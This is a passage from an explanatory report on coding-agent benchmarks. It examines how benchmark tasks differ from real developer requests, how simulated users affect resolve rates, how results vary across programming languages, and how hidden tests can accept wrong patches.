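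In a pilot, four models attempted the 700 tasks both with the full description at once and with it split into three messages. Splitting the description roughly doubled the cost but had no stable effect on resolve rates, which rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than they varied between runs. Adding the questions made no stable difference either. Slinko and colleagues ran each condition three times and did no significance tests, so they could have missed a small effect. The result is also specific to this design. The three messages together contained every requirement in the original description, and the agent received all three whatever it did, so it never had to find out what the user wanted.

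### Different changes under the same label

Two benchmarks may require different work even if both consist of bug fixes or both consist of new features. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compares the gold patches of 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Main label | How its makers chose or built the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
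| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Bug fix | GitHub issues, screened by developers |
| SWE-Gym Lite | 230 | Bug fix | GitHub issues from other repositories |
| FEA-Bench | 1,401 | Feature | Pull requests that add functions or classes |
| FeatBench | 156 | Feature | Pull requests that change existing functions without adding or deleting any |
| FeatureBench | 200 | Feature | Working code with at least 100 lines removed, for the agent to restore |

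They described each patch on three axes. Spread is how widely the change is distributed. One of its two indicators is the share of the repository's directories that the changed files lie in. The other is entropy, which measures how evenly the changed lines are divided among the files:

H = −(1 / log₂ n) Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here n is the number of files and p_k is file k's share of the changed lines. If a patch changes two files, a 50/50 split of the changed lines gives 1 and a 90/10 split gives 0.47.

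Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the total number of added and deleted lines. A patch that only adds code scores 1, and one that replaces ten lines with ten others scores 0.5. Centrality describes the code around the change using four indicators, each measured as a share of the repository's total: how much other modules import the affected modules, how much the affected modules import, how many commits in the last 180 days touched the same files, and how large and complex the changed functions are.

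Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two axes, and the two bug-fixing sets differed on all three. Some of these differences may be small, because the statistical procedure could separate benchmarks that were only a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Others follow from how the benchmarks were built. Novelty in FeatureBench is close to 1 because restoring deleted code consists almost entirely of adding lines. FeatBench, which excludes new functions, falls into the same novelty group as SWE-Gym Lite, a set of bug fixes.

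In 14,922 runs with six combinations of model and scaffold, solved tasks tended to have lower spread and centrality than unsolved ones. The associations were weak to moderate (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.14 and 0.35), and Shayanfar and colleagues did not adjust them for differences between benchmarks or repositories. If the pattern holds, an agent could score higher on one feature benchmark than on another simply because the changes in the first are more concentrated.

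They suggest that a team compute the same profile for its own completed changes and look for kinds of change that a benchmark lacks. This needs only the patches and the repository's history. The profile does not capture how unclear the request was or how much business knowledge the change required, so two sets of tasks with the same profile may still differ in difficulty.

### How people word their requests

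*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the opening messages of 718 SWE-chat sessions with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It found that 88% of the real requests stated only the problem or the wanted feature, sometimes with extra detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. The other benchmark descriptions also included information such as the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug or the software versions involved. 87% of the real requests were casual in tone, while 94% of the benchmark descriptions were formal.

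Garg, Steenhoek and Huang had already tried to correct for this in *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025). They rewrote formal issues as the kind of request a user types, using patterns from developers' real exchanges with coding agents, and gave the system this single message instead of the original. Kim and colleagues object that such a rewrite changes several properties of the request at once, so if the score falls, nobody can tell whether the casual tone or the missing information caused it.

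To separate the two, the researchers took 381 tasks whose descriptions contained every kind of information they wanted to study. A model sorted the sentences by kind and rewrote them in a casual style. The researchers could then remove one kind of information at a time while keeping the repository and tests the same. Four models attempted these versions.

| Change to the request | Average effect on bug fixes | Average effect on feature requests |
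|---|---|---|
| Casual style, same information | 0.0 points | −1.8 points |
| Reproduction steps, environment and extra details removed | −1.8 points | Not applicable |
| Desired behaviour then removed | −8.0 points | Not applicable |
| Motivation removed | Not applicable | −3.4 points |

Style made no significant difference to any model. In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues gave seven models requests with the same mix of information as the SWE-chat messages. Resolve rates fell by an average of 6.4 points, and the order of the models changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth to second. None of the seven was among the strongest models of the time.

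Kim and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmark scores overstate performance on real requests. The hidden tests make this conclusion less certain. Suppose an issue says that a function should return an empty list instead of crashing. If that sentence is removed, the hidden test still requires an empty list, so an agent that raises a clear error message fails, even though a user who never mentioned the empty list might have been happy with either. Some of the lost points therefore come from guesses that real users would have accepted, or that a colleague would have avoided by asking.

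In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in three settings. The agent received the full issue in the first setting and only a vague summary written by GPT-4o in the second. In the third, it received the summary but could ask questions of another copy of GPT-4o, which played the user and had the full issue. Asking questions raised every model's resolve rate, by up to 74% relative to the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its full-issue performance this way, but Llama 3.1 70B recovered only 54%.

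In that experiment, the instructions required the models to ask questions. When the models could choose, most of them rarely did. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them a random mixture of full and summarised issues and checked whether they asked questions only about the summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 74% of the time with a neutral instruction and 89% when told that asking was critical. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when strongly encouraged to, so it scored 50%, the same as guessing.

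The summaries were an extreme case. The prompt told GPT-4o to leave out so much that a coding agent could not solve the issue, and the summaries kept an average of only 18% of the original words. The researchers found that issues real users had left vague contained more code, error messages and other concrete details. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, since it knew which files needed changing. Ambig-SWE is good evidence about whether a model notices that information is missing, but it probably exaggerates how much ordinary vagueness hurts performance.

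Studies differ on which details matter most. In *RealSWE*, it was the desired behaviour. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that vaguer descriptions lowered success from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 tasks. Error information was the best predictor of success in that study, while expected behaviour was only moderately associated with success. In an experiment on 65 complete bug reports in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), removing the expected behaviour had no significant effect, but removing suggested fixes cut the odds of success by about a third.

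Part of the disagreement may arise because how much a detail helps seems to depend on what else is in the request. The bug-report experiment removed the expected behaviour but left in the suggested fix, from which an agent can often infer that behaviour. Kim and colleagues removed the desired behaviour after most other details had gone. They saw the same effect in other combinations, but their scheme had no separate category for suggested fixes.

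Benchmark makers have also added hints to the wording of tasks, such as the requirements and function names in SWE-Bench Pro. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) measures the effect of hints that spare models from guessing the names, locations and call formats that the tests rely on, without showing how to solve the task. On 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, these hints raised the share resolved from 10.3% to 29.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 55.9% to 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

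Adding descriptions of behaviour that another model had derived from the gold patch raised DeepSeek's resolve rate to 72.1%. That figure is unreliable, because much the same information in a different layout gave only 27.9%, and the researchers ran each version once. A description written from the solution can also easily give part of it away. Someone who sends an assistant one sentence should not expect the resolve rate it achieves with a page of requirements.

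### Questions, tests and refactoring

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) is the main attempt to cover more kinds of work. Engineers wrote its 284 tasks for 18 open-source repositories. The agent answers a question about the code in 124 tasks, writes tests in 90, and refactors code (improves its structure without changing what it does) in 70.

A developer might ask these questions when joining a project or investigating a fault. One is why replies in SimpleLogin, an email service, sometimes reach the wrong user. Besides reading the code, the agent has to run the application, show that two contacts can share a reply address, trace several replies to different users, and find out what happens when no contact matches. GPT-5.4 set up a database and demonstrated the first two points precisely, but it failed the task because it never tried a reply with no matching contact.

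For test writing, the agent's tests must pass on the working code and fail when the grader replaces the relevant part with code that does nothing. This is a crude form of mutation testing. For refactoring, the project's tests must still pass. In all three categories, a language model also applies written criteria to qualities that can't be checked by running the code.

GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored highest, at 43.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code at 41.9%. GPT-5.4 did better at writing tests (44.4% against 38.5%) and Opus at refactoring (48.6% against 44.3%), but each category had so few tasks that these differences could be due to chance. Each model was inconsistent, succeeding in all three attempts on only 29.2% of tasks. Stronger models have been released since, so these figures are weak evidence of what assistants can do now.

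SWE-Atlas has had limited influence on how companies report on their models. Of the three recent reports Berndt and colleagues examined, only GPT-6 Astra's included it, and that report used only the part with questions. Planning and code review remain largely uncovered. Slinko and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a program could check them, since a good plan can take many forms and can't be tested by running code until someone has implemented it.

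### Simulated users

Every SWE-Atlas task consists of one message. In other benchmarks, a language model plays the user, so the conversation depends on what the agent does. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) converts 75 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of SWE-Atlas into conversations of this kind. The simulated user is given the full requirements but begins with a vague request. It then inspects the agent's changes, criticises them and adds requirements one at a time. Its personality is based on the most common kind of user in SWE-chat, an expert who writes short messages and objects to details.

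GPT-5.5 resolved 48.0% of the tasks with the complete description and 24.7% with the simulated user, while its cost per attempt rose from $2.78 to $9.84. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7% to 26.7%, and its cost per attempt rose from $5.09 to $11.80. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%.

These losses seem to contradict the JetBrains pilot, in which revealing the description in parts barely changed resolve rates, but differences in design could explain the discrepancy. The pilot gave the agent every requirement automatically. In *SWE-INTERACT*, the agent had to keep going back to the user and could submit its work before hearing everything, as the model Kimi K2.6 usually did after the first correction. Raghavendra and colleagues also picked tasks with complicated, layered instructions, which gave the agent more to forget.

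GPT-5.5 labeled the causes of failure in 287 failed attempts. Forgotten requirements and ordinary programming mistakes each made up about a third of the labels. But about 12% were for requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, which is a fault of the benchmark, not the agent. The user's personality had less influence. With a neutral user who supplied requirements on request, GPT-5.5 resolved 29.3% of the tasks, still far below 48.0%.

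In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions with real users. Each task has a simulated user with the original user's goals and objections, who speaks only when the agent's progress gives it a reason to. Besides checking the final code, they counted how often the simulated user had to correct the agent. Stronger agents generally completed more of the work and needed fewer corrections. A resolve rate alone would not show the difference in corrections, which matters to anyone who has to supervise the agent.

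The researchers kept fewer than 1% of the recorded sessions. Each session needed a public repository, a recoverable version of the code and a result that the researchers could check on their own machines. They rejected sessions whose main purpose was to deploy software, manage pull requests or use private accounts. The conversations are real, but the selection removed the kinds of work that are hard to reproduce, much as SWE-bench's filters removed most pull requests.

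A simulated user based on one recorded session can also reflect only what came up in that session. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which replays recorded sessions with new agents, gives the example of an agent that fills the code with comments. If the original user never reacted to comments, the simulated one ignores them, though the real person might have been annoyed. *SWE-Journey* (2026) relies less on single sessions. It combines four types of user, drawn from real interactions, with long tasks that an automated pipeline generates, so the doubts about synthetic tasks apply again.

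### One realistic benchmark or many?

Kim and colleagues matched their requests to SWE-chat, and *SWE-INTERACT* took its typical user from the same collection. Both treat SWE-chat as a reasonable picture of how developers use coding agents. Slinko and colleagues disagree with this approach, arguing that no universal realistic benchmark exists. They say benchmark makers should name a group of users, measure what those users ask for and adjust the benchmark to match.

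The data support the claim that requests differ between groups of developers. The SWE-chat requests that Kim and colleagues studied averaged 1,427 characters, or more than 200 words of ordinary English, while the first messages in the JetBrains sessions averaged 31 words. Some of this difference could come from how each study treated pasted code and error logs, but a realistic length for one group would be unusual for the other. The alignment score also depends on which group is used for comparison. Tasks split into three messages scored 59.6 against the JetBrains sessions and, in a smaller set of 64 tasks, 36.9 against SWE-chat.

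The case for a shared benchmark is mainly practical. If every company reports results on tasks that match its own users, buyers can't compare the products, and a company could choose the user group on which its model scores best. Few outsiders have thousands of private sessions to measure. Slinko and colleagues answer that makers can publish the target distributions without revealing any conversation, and that a public collection can serve as a substitute if it is disclosed as one. They also concede that matching common requests crowds out rare ones. A command that deletes data may be one message in ten thousand and still matter more than all the others, so they would test such cases separately. Any target distribution also needs a date, because people change what they ask for as assistants improve.

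Nobody has yet shown that a closer match makes a benchmark more useful. In the JetBrains pilot, the alignment score rose from 0 to 77.8 without a stable change in resolve rates. A buyer interested only in completed code changes would have learned little from the adjustment apart from the higher cost. A proper test would calibrate benchmarks to several groups of users and check whether each benchmark predicts which assistant its group works best with. The closest to this so far is a user study for *SWE-WhatIf*, in which developers replayed their own past sessions with different agents, so the target was one person's work and that person could judge the result.

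## Do results in Python hold for other programming languages?

Most coding benchmarks contain only Python, so their results may not hold for developers who work in Rust or Java. The gap between languages varies by model. On identical contest problems, one open model scored 71.1% in Python and 70.5% in Rust, while another scored 64.4% in Python and 2.8% in Rust. On tasks from real repositories, systems have scored far lower outside Python, but those tasks also differ in project, difficulty and how well the scaffold suits them, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to language.

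### Why most benchmarks use Python

A grader can run a Python program as soon as the model has written it. For a Rust or C++ program, a compiler must first translate the code into machine code, and a build tool must fetch the right version of every library and join the parts together. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* that these steps can fail for reasons unrelated to whether the model understood the problem.

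Benchmark makers have to set up a working environment for every task. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a set of 1,632 tasks in seven languages other than Python, took researchers at ByteDance about a year to produce. The environments also need a lot of storage. According to Yang and colleagues, those for SWE-bench's 2,294 Python tasks take up 1.2 terabytes. SWE-bench Multimodal, a sister benchmark, needs just as much space for only 517 tasks because JavaScript's package tools take up more room.

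Public code, tutorials and question-and-answer sites are concentrated on a few popular languages, including Python, so models tend to handle Python well and benchmark makers have many projects to draw on.

Later benchmarks such as SWE-bench followed HumanEval in using only Python, and SWE-smith's training tasks are also all in Python. A company that trains and tests a model only on Python repairs can miss a weakness in Java.

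### What could differ in another language

Developers usually train models on less Rust than Python, and may have given them extra training only in Python. The languages also have different requirements. Python reports many mistakes only when the program reaches the faulty line, while Rust's compiler checks every line in advance and rejects the program if the types don't match.

*Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (Xiang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the compile errors that agents ran into on 500 tasks from Rust projects. Agents in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, averaged three compile errors per task. Across all the scaffolds, about 44% of the errors involved names or modules that the compiler couldn't find. Another 33% involved Rust's types and its traits, which are sets of methods that a type promises to provide. For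 example, in a task from the template library Askama, an agent kept calling a method on an object whose type didn't meet the conditions for having it.

A strict compiler can also help, but only if the model can run it and try again. Its error messages point to faults that might not show up in a Python program until much later.

Build tools cause problems even before the repair starts. Agents usually try to reproduce a bug with a small test program, and in Rust that program needs a correct list of dependencies and paths. The best of the existing agents that Xiang and colleagues tested reproduced the problem in 55.5% of the tasks. Over half of the failures they inspected came from wrongly configured dependencies or paths. When they switched off the reproduction stage, the resolve rate fell by 42%.

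Finally, many scaffolds assume Python. The instructions that Yang and colleagues gave their agent describe the project as a Python repository and suggest running a script with the `python` command. ByteDance's researchers had to repair several such assumptions in the three scaffolds they adapted:

- OpenHands turned tabs into spaces when it displayed a change, which made the resulting patches unusable. This was especially important in Go, whose code uses tabs for indentation.
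- In C and C++, compiled files could get into the submitted change and stop the grader from applying it.
- Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, starts from an outline of the repository. In some TypeScript projects, the outline alone was longer than the model could read.

None of these faults involves the model's knowledge of the language, but all of them can lower its score.

### Translating the same tasks

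The most direct way to isolate the effect of language is to set the same problems in several languages. MultiPL-E, published in 2023, translated the problems and tests from HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of small Python exercises, into 19 languages.

In the `incr_list` problem, for example, the Python header only has to name the function and its input. A Rust header must also specify that the input and output are lists of whole numbers, so the translation program has to work out types that Python leaves unstated. The tests also have to change. One short line of Python can check that an empty list returns an empty list, but a Rust test may have to specify the type of element the empty list would hold. Comparing a function's result with the number 10 takes one line in Python and several in Java. Researchers have to write these translation rules separately for each language, and a mistake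 in one can make correct solutions fail in that language alone.

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny et al., 2026) avoided most of this work by dropping the function header. It adapts LiveCodeBench, a Python benchmark that keeps adding new problems from programming contests, so that every solution is a complete program that reads and prints text. A test for `incr_list` would supply `1 2 3` and expect `2 3 4` in any language. Problems from two of the three contest sites already had this form. For the third, LeetCode, the researchers converted the tests automatically, writing lists as space-separated values and putting the number of rows before each table. They inspected about 500 tasks and found no inconsistencies caused by a feature of one language.

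They then gave 24 open models the problems released between February and May 2025, in 12 languages, and averaged the scores over ten runs. Python had the highest average across the models, at about 48%. Java and C++ followed at about 44%, the next eight languages fell between 33% and 39%, and Scala came last at under 29%.

These averages conceal very different patterns in individual models:

| Language | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B Thinking | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B |
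|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 71.1% | 74.0% | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| C++ | 72.3% | 75.8% | 68.0% | 44.2% |
| Java | 70.4% | 73.9% | 67.8% | 40.8% |
| Kotlin | 71.0% | 67.7% | 66.0% | 17.3% |
| JavaScript | 70.5% | 67.0% | 64.6% | 10.8% |
| TypeScript | 70.3% | 62.5% | 58.9% | 10.5% |
| PHP | 66.1% | 69.0% | 61.6% | 15.8% |
| C# | 57.3% | 66.5% | 61.6% | 29.9% |
| Go | 69.9% | 56.7% | 55.0% | 11.5% |
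| Ruby | 70.2% | 49.4% | 62.4% | 18.3% |
| Rust | 70.5% | 47.7% | 63.1% | 2.8% |
| Scala | 54.1% | 57.6% | 62.3% | 6.0% |

How much performance drops outside Python depends on the model. Jiang and colleagues write that the abilities of leading models fall steeply in languages such as Rust. This is true of Nemotron, but GPT-OSS-120B did about as well in nine of the other languages as in Python, apart from a modest drop in PHP. The ranking of models also changes between languages. Qwen3 scored higher than GPT-OSS-120B in Python but 23 points lower in Rust, so a team that used Python scores to choose between them for Rust would pick the weaker model.

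Ivanova and colleagues call Nemotron's pattern overfitting to Python and link it to a lack of explicit training in several languages. The explanation is plausible, since the model couldn't have scored 64% in Python without some grasp of algorithms, but it could not reliably express what it had learned about solving contest problems in Rust.

Some of the smaller gaps probably have a more mundane cause. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8% in TypeScript but 6.3% in JavaScript. TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with type annotations, so a model that can solve a problem in one should be able to solve it in the other. Qwen may have read input in a way that failed in the JavaScript set-up. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed input format can penalise a model for mishandling text even when its algorithm is sound. GPT-OSS-120B's low scores in C# and Scala could have a similar cause.

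Python scores on the converted problems differed from the published LiveCodeBench scores by about three points on average. This comparison shows that the new format did little harm in Python, but it couldn't reveal a fault in the set-up for C# or Scala. Speed can't explain Python's lead, because every program had the same six seconds per test and Python usually runs more slowly than C++ or Rust.

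The study included no proprietary models, so it doesn't show whether the leading ones have similar gaps. Contest problems also leave out most of what makes languages different in practice, such as their libraries and build tools. ProgramBench's tests check only a program's behaviour, so the same tests could grade Python and Rust versions of a program, which could extend the comparison to larger programs.

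### Mining repositories in other languages

A whole repository and its history are hard to translate, so researchers who want realistic tasks in other languages have repeated SWE-bench's procedure on projects written in those languages. The tasks then reflect each language's libraries, build tools and programming habits, but they are no longer the same across languages.

Compilers complicate the selection of tasks. SWE-bench's filter depends on tests that go from failing to passing. In Python, a test that calls a missing function fails while the other tests run normally. In a compiled language, that call can stop the whole test program from compiling, so no test gives a result. *Multi-SWE-bench* therefore also records tests that go from "no result" to passing. In its tasks from simdjson, a C++ library, an average of 41.5 tests per task do this, while almost none go from failing to passing.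 Xiang and colleagues instead counted a failed compilation as a failed test.

The ByteDance researchers hired 68 reviewers to check 2,456 candidate tasks from 39 repositories, and discarded a third of the tasks. They then ran nine models in the three adapted scaffolds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands had the highest Python score, resolving 52.2% of SWE-bench Verified, but it resolved 21.9% of the tasks in Java, 15.9% in Rust, 7.5% in Go and 2.2% in TypeScript.

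Several other benchmarks use the same approach. SWE-bench Multilingual, which Yang and colleagues introduced alongside SWE-smith, has 300 tasks in nine languages. SWE-PolyBench covers Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Python. Xiang and colleagues built Rust-SWE-bench because the existing sets had so little Rust. It has 500 tasks from 34 projects. SWE-bench Multilingual has only 43 Rust tasks, so a score of 50% on them has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Of the newer benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro covers four languages in its public set and DeepSWE covers five.

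The best existing agent on Rust-SWE-bench, again Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, resolved 21.2% of the tasks. Xiang and colleagues built their own scaffold, RustForger, which sets up a separate, clean project for reproducing the bug and can trace which functions run. With the same model, RustForger resolved 28.6%. Some of the apparent weakness in Rust was therefore due to a scaffold that didn't suit the language.

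These models date from early 2025, and current ones would do much better. The comparisons between languages are still a useful example of how hard such gaps are to interpret.

### Why gaps between mined sets mislead

Suppose a system solves 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones in both Python and Rust. If 80% of the Python tasks are easy, its Python score is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. If only 40% of the Rust tasks are easy, its Rust score is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. The 20-point gap comes entirely from the difference in task difficulty.

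The Python and JavaScript tasks differ in difficulty. Reviewers estimated how long each task would take a developer, and *Multi-SWE-bench* classes a task as easy if the estimate is under 15 minutes and hard if it is over an hour. In SWE-bench Verified, which contains only Python tasks, 39% are easy and 9% are hard, compared with 3% and 68% of the JavaScript tasks.

The published resolve rates for each difficulty level allow a rough correction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands resolved 48.1% of the easy Java tasks, 23.1% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. If the Java set had the Python set's mix of difficulty, its score would have been about 30.7% (0.388 × 48.1 + 0.522 × 23.1 + 0.09 × 0). The last column of the table gives the results of the same calculation for every language.

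| Language | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Resolved | Resolved with Python's mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 39% | 9% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Java | 21% | 28% | 21.9% | 30.7% |
| Rust | 28% | 20% | 15.9% | 16.6% |
| C++ | 22% | 33% | 14.7% | 20.6% |
| C | 23% | 34% | 8.6% | 11.2% |
| Go | 33% | 31% | 7.5% | 9.3% |
| JavaScript | 3% | 68% | 5.1% | 15.9% |
| TypeScript | 32% | 29% | 2.2% | 2.4% |

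The correction removes about 9 of the 30 points between Python and Java. It also triples the JavaScript score, but that increase depends heavily on ten easy tasks. The results for Rust, Go and TypeScript barely change. Differences in task difficulty, as the reviewers rated it, therefore explain only part of the gap.

The rest doesn't necessarily come from language, because the difficulty ratings may not be comparable. Different people rated the Python tasks and the others, and tasks with the same label differ in size. On average, an easy Python fix changes 5 lines in one file, while an easy Go fix changes 27 lines in nearly three files.

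Most of the language sets in this benchmark also each depend heavily on one project. Of the 428 Go tasks, 397 come from GitHub's command-line tool, so a Go score mostly measures performance on that one program. The web framework Svelte supplies 272 of the 356 JavaScript tasks, and the interface library Material UI supplies 174 of the 224 TypeScript tasks.

The scaffold seems to have affected the TypeScript results. In OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 11.6% of the TypeScript tasks, but its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved only 2.2%. In another scaffold, SWE-agent, the newer model resolved 11.2%. It is unlikely to have become five times worse at TypeScript, so it probably worked badly with this version of OpenHands.

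The ByteDance researchers name three causes: harder tasks, scaffolds tuned for Python and the complexity of the other languages. Their evidence for the third is the weakest. For instance, they list dynamic typing, in which a program checks types only as it runs, among the difficulties of JavaScript and TypeScript, but Python has dynamic typing too.

Fixes in Rust-SWE-bench are also larger, changing 140 lines on average, compared with 14 in SWE-bench Verified. Xiang and colleagues suggest that complex changes are a routine part of maintaining Rust code. The Rust median is about 40 lines, though, so a few very large fixes raise the Rust average. The choice of projects may also affect the comparison, and SWE-bench Verified, as a screened subset, may not be typical of Python work either.

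Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Kozuchi Agent*, ran the same agent, built on the open model Qwen3.5-27B, on Python and Java tasks. For each task, the agent made eight attempts and chose among them using tests it had written itself. It resolved 74.8% of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 32.0% (41 of 128) of the Java tasks in Multi-SWE-bench.

The agent ranked 4th of 42 systems on the Java tasks and 12th of 135 on the Python ones. If it were particularly weak at Java, it should have ranked lower there. Its low Java score instead suggests that the Java tasks are hard for nearly every system. The cause could be the tasks themselves, a weakness that many models share, or problems with the grader. Bahrami and colleagues list Java-specific problems with the evaluation software among the main causes of the remaining failures. The ranks are imperfect evidence, since the makers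 of some strong Python systems may never have submitted them to the Java leaderboard.

Comparing systems on the same tasks within one language avoids most of these problems. A team that writes Java can learn more from how two assistants perform on the same Java tasks than from how far either one's Java score falls below its Python score.

### Does training in Python carry over?

Another way to study transfer is to keep the test tasks the same and change only the model's training data. Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, did this for one part of a coding agent's job, finding the files that need changing. They trained three small models, each with fewer than two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on recorded searches by a stronger model. They trained one version of each model only on searches in Python projects, and another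 on about the same number of searches spread over eight languages, including Python.

The researchers tested both versions on 300 tasks in the seven languages other than Python. They scored the files that each model named by F1, which combines precision (the share of the named files that are right) and recall (the share of the right files that the model named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

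If two files need changing and a model lists four, including those two, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67.

Models trained only on Python scored lower than those trained on several languages, and the size of the gap depended on the search tool. With `grep`, which finds exact strings and text patterns, the gap averaged 14.90 points. With `colgrep`, which accepts a description in ordinary English and looks for code with a similar meaning, it was only 2.13 points. All three models showed the same pattern.

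Lasbordes and colleagues explain this by what each tool requires of the model. To find a function with `grep`, a model has to guess how a Go or Rust programmer would have written it. With `colgrep`, it can describe what the function does, and the tool matches the description to code in any of the languages. Knowledge of other languages is still needed, but much of it is now in the search tool. Whether a skill carries over from Python can therefore depend on the tools a model uses as well as on the model itself.

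The experiment's results may not apply to larger models, which know many languages from their original training and might lose much less with `grep`. Finding the right file is also only the first step in a repair, and a model that finds the right Rust file may still be unable to write Rust that compiles.

### Do research findings in Python carry over?

Researchers also use Python benchmarks to decide how to build coding assistants, and their conclusions may not hold for other languages. *The Recall Trap* (Adkins and Trapaidze, 2026) tested one such conclusion for assistants that show a model a fixed number of code excerpts and give it one attempt at a fix. An assistant with room for 12 excerpts can show one from each of 12 files or several from each of about five. Showing 12 files makes it more likely that the right one is included.

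On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 46.8% of the tasks when given fewer files in more depth, compared with 39.2% when given one excerpt per file. The 7.6-point gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0003).

Adkins and Trapaidze then tested the same choice on SWE-PolyBench, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. They preregistered the main analysis, fixing it before they collected the data. Across 617 model-task pairs, only the deeper excerpts led to success in 39 and only the broader ones in 23, a gain of 2.59 percentage points for the deeper excerpts. If the choice made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5.6% of the time (p = 0.056). That is just above the usual 5% threshold, so the test did not confirm the Python finding in other languages.

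The study did not refute the finding either. The researchers had planned for about 1,000 pairs, but many tasks failed a check that their reference solutions worked. TypeScript was affected most, with at most 37 of its 125 tasks left for either model. With the remaining sample, the researchers could reliably detect only a gain of about 3.6 points or more.

The results show no clear pattern by language. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 8.1 points in JavaScript but lost 2.7 in Java and 1.3 in Python. Qwen3-Coder gained 10 points in Python and nothing in the other three languages. None of these results remains significant after correcting for eight comparisons.

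Adkins and Trapaidze conclude that the choice of tasks matters and the language doesn't, mainly because GPT-5.6 Sol gained 7.6 points on one set of Python tasks and nothing on another. The data are too limited to show that language doesn't matter. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted only 79 Python tasks from SWE-PolyBench, and its result changed on 13 of them. This gives a margin of error of about nine points, just wide enough to include the original gain. But the result does support a broader caution that a finding from SWE-bench Verified may not carry over even to other Python projects.

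### Rarer languages, mixed projects and requests in other human languages

Benchmarks that cover rarer languages mostly use short problems. Multi-LCB leaves out Swift, Haskell and R. Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, which reuses some of the same contest problems, adds Lua, R, Julia, OCaml and Fortran. mHumanEval extends HumanEval to 25 programming languages, including COBOL and MATLAB. A company that uses COBOL mainly needs to maintain large, old systems, and solving a short problem such as `incr_list` in COBOL is weak evidence that a model could do that. Benchmarks mined from repositories provide little evidence about rarer languages, and even Multi-SWE-bench has no C#, PHP, Kotlin or Swift.

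Real projects often combine languages. A web service may have a server in Go, performance-critical parts in C++ and a browser interface in TypeScript. ByteDance's researchers measured how mixed each repository was by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the code written in language i. A repository in a single language scores 0, and the value rises as the code is spread more evenly over more languages. Systems generally resolved fewer tasks in the more mixed repositories. Those repositories also differ from the others in size and purpose, so the mix of languages may not be the cause. The benchmark assigns each task to one language, so its results don't show how well an agent handles a fix that needs matching changes in two languages.

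Researchers have paid even less attention to the human language of the request. HumanEval-XL and mHumanEval translate HumanEval's descriptions into other human languages, but both cover only short functions. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which models, including Claude 3.7, translated code between programming languages more accurately when the instructions were in English. The same could be true of repairs in large repositories. Researchers could test this by translating the issues in SWE-bench Verified into languages such as Japanese or Portuguese while keeping the code and tests the same, much as Kim and colleagues changed the tone of requests without changing their content.

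## Do the tests accept wrong solutions and reject right ones?

A benchmark's hidden tests commonly accept wrong patches (proposed code changes) and reject correct ones. Researchers who studied three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong. OpenAI found that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks have faults that make correct solutions likely to fail. The two errors have opposite effects on scores, so they can partly cancel in an average. But both make strong and weak systems look more alike than they are, so they don't cancel when systems are compared.

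### More tests for HumanEval

Problem 58 in HumanEval asks for a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's solution found the common elements and sorted them, but then converted the result to a set, a Python type that doesn't keep its elements in order. The solution passed because the order happened to come out right for the few lists in the benchmark's tests.

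*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) looked for such errors by adding tests. Its tool, EvalPlus, prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution and some of the existing tests to get difficult inputs. It then alters those inputs mechanically, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has hundreds. It runs the model's solution and the reference solution on every input and counts the model's solution as wrong if the outputs ever differ. A difference doesn't show an error if the function was never supposed to handle the input, so the researchers wrote conditions for each problem, such as n being greater than 0, and discarded inputs that violated them.

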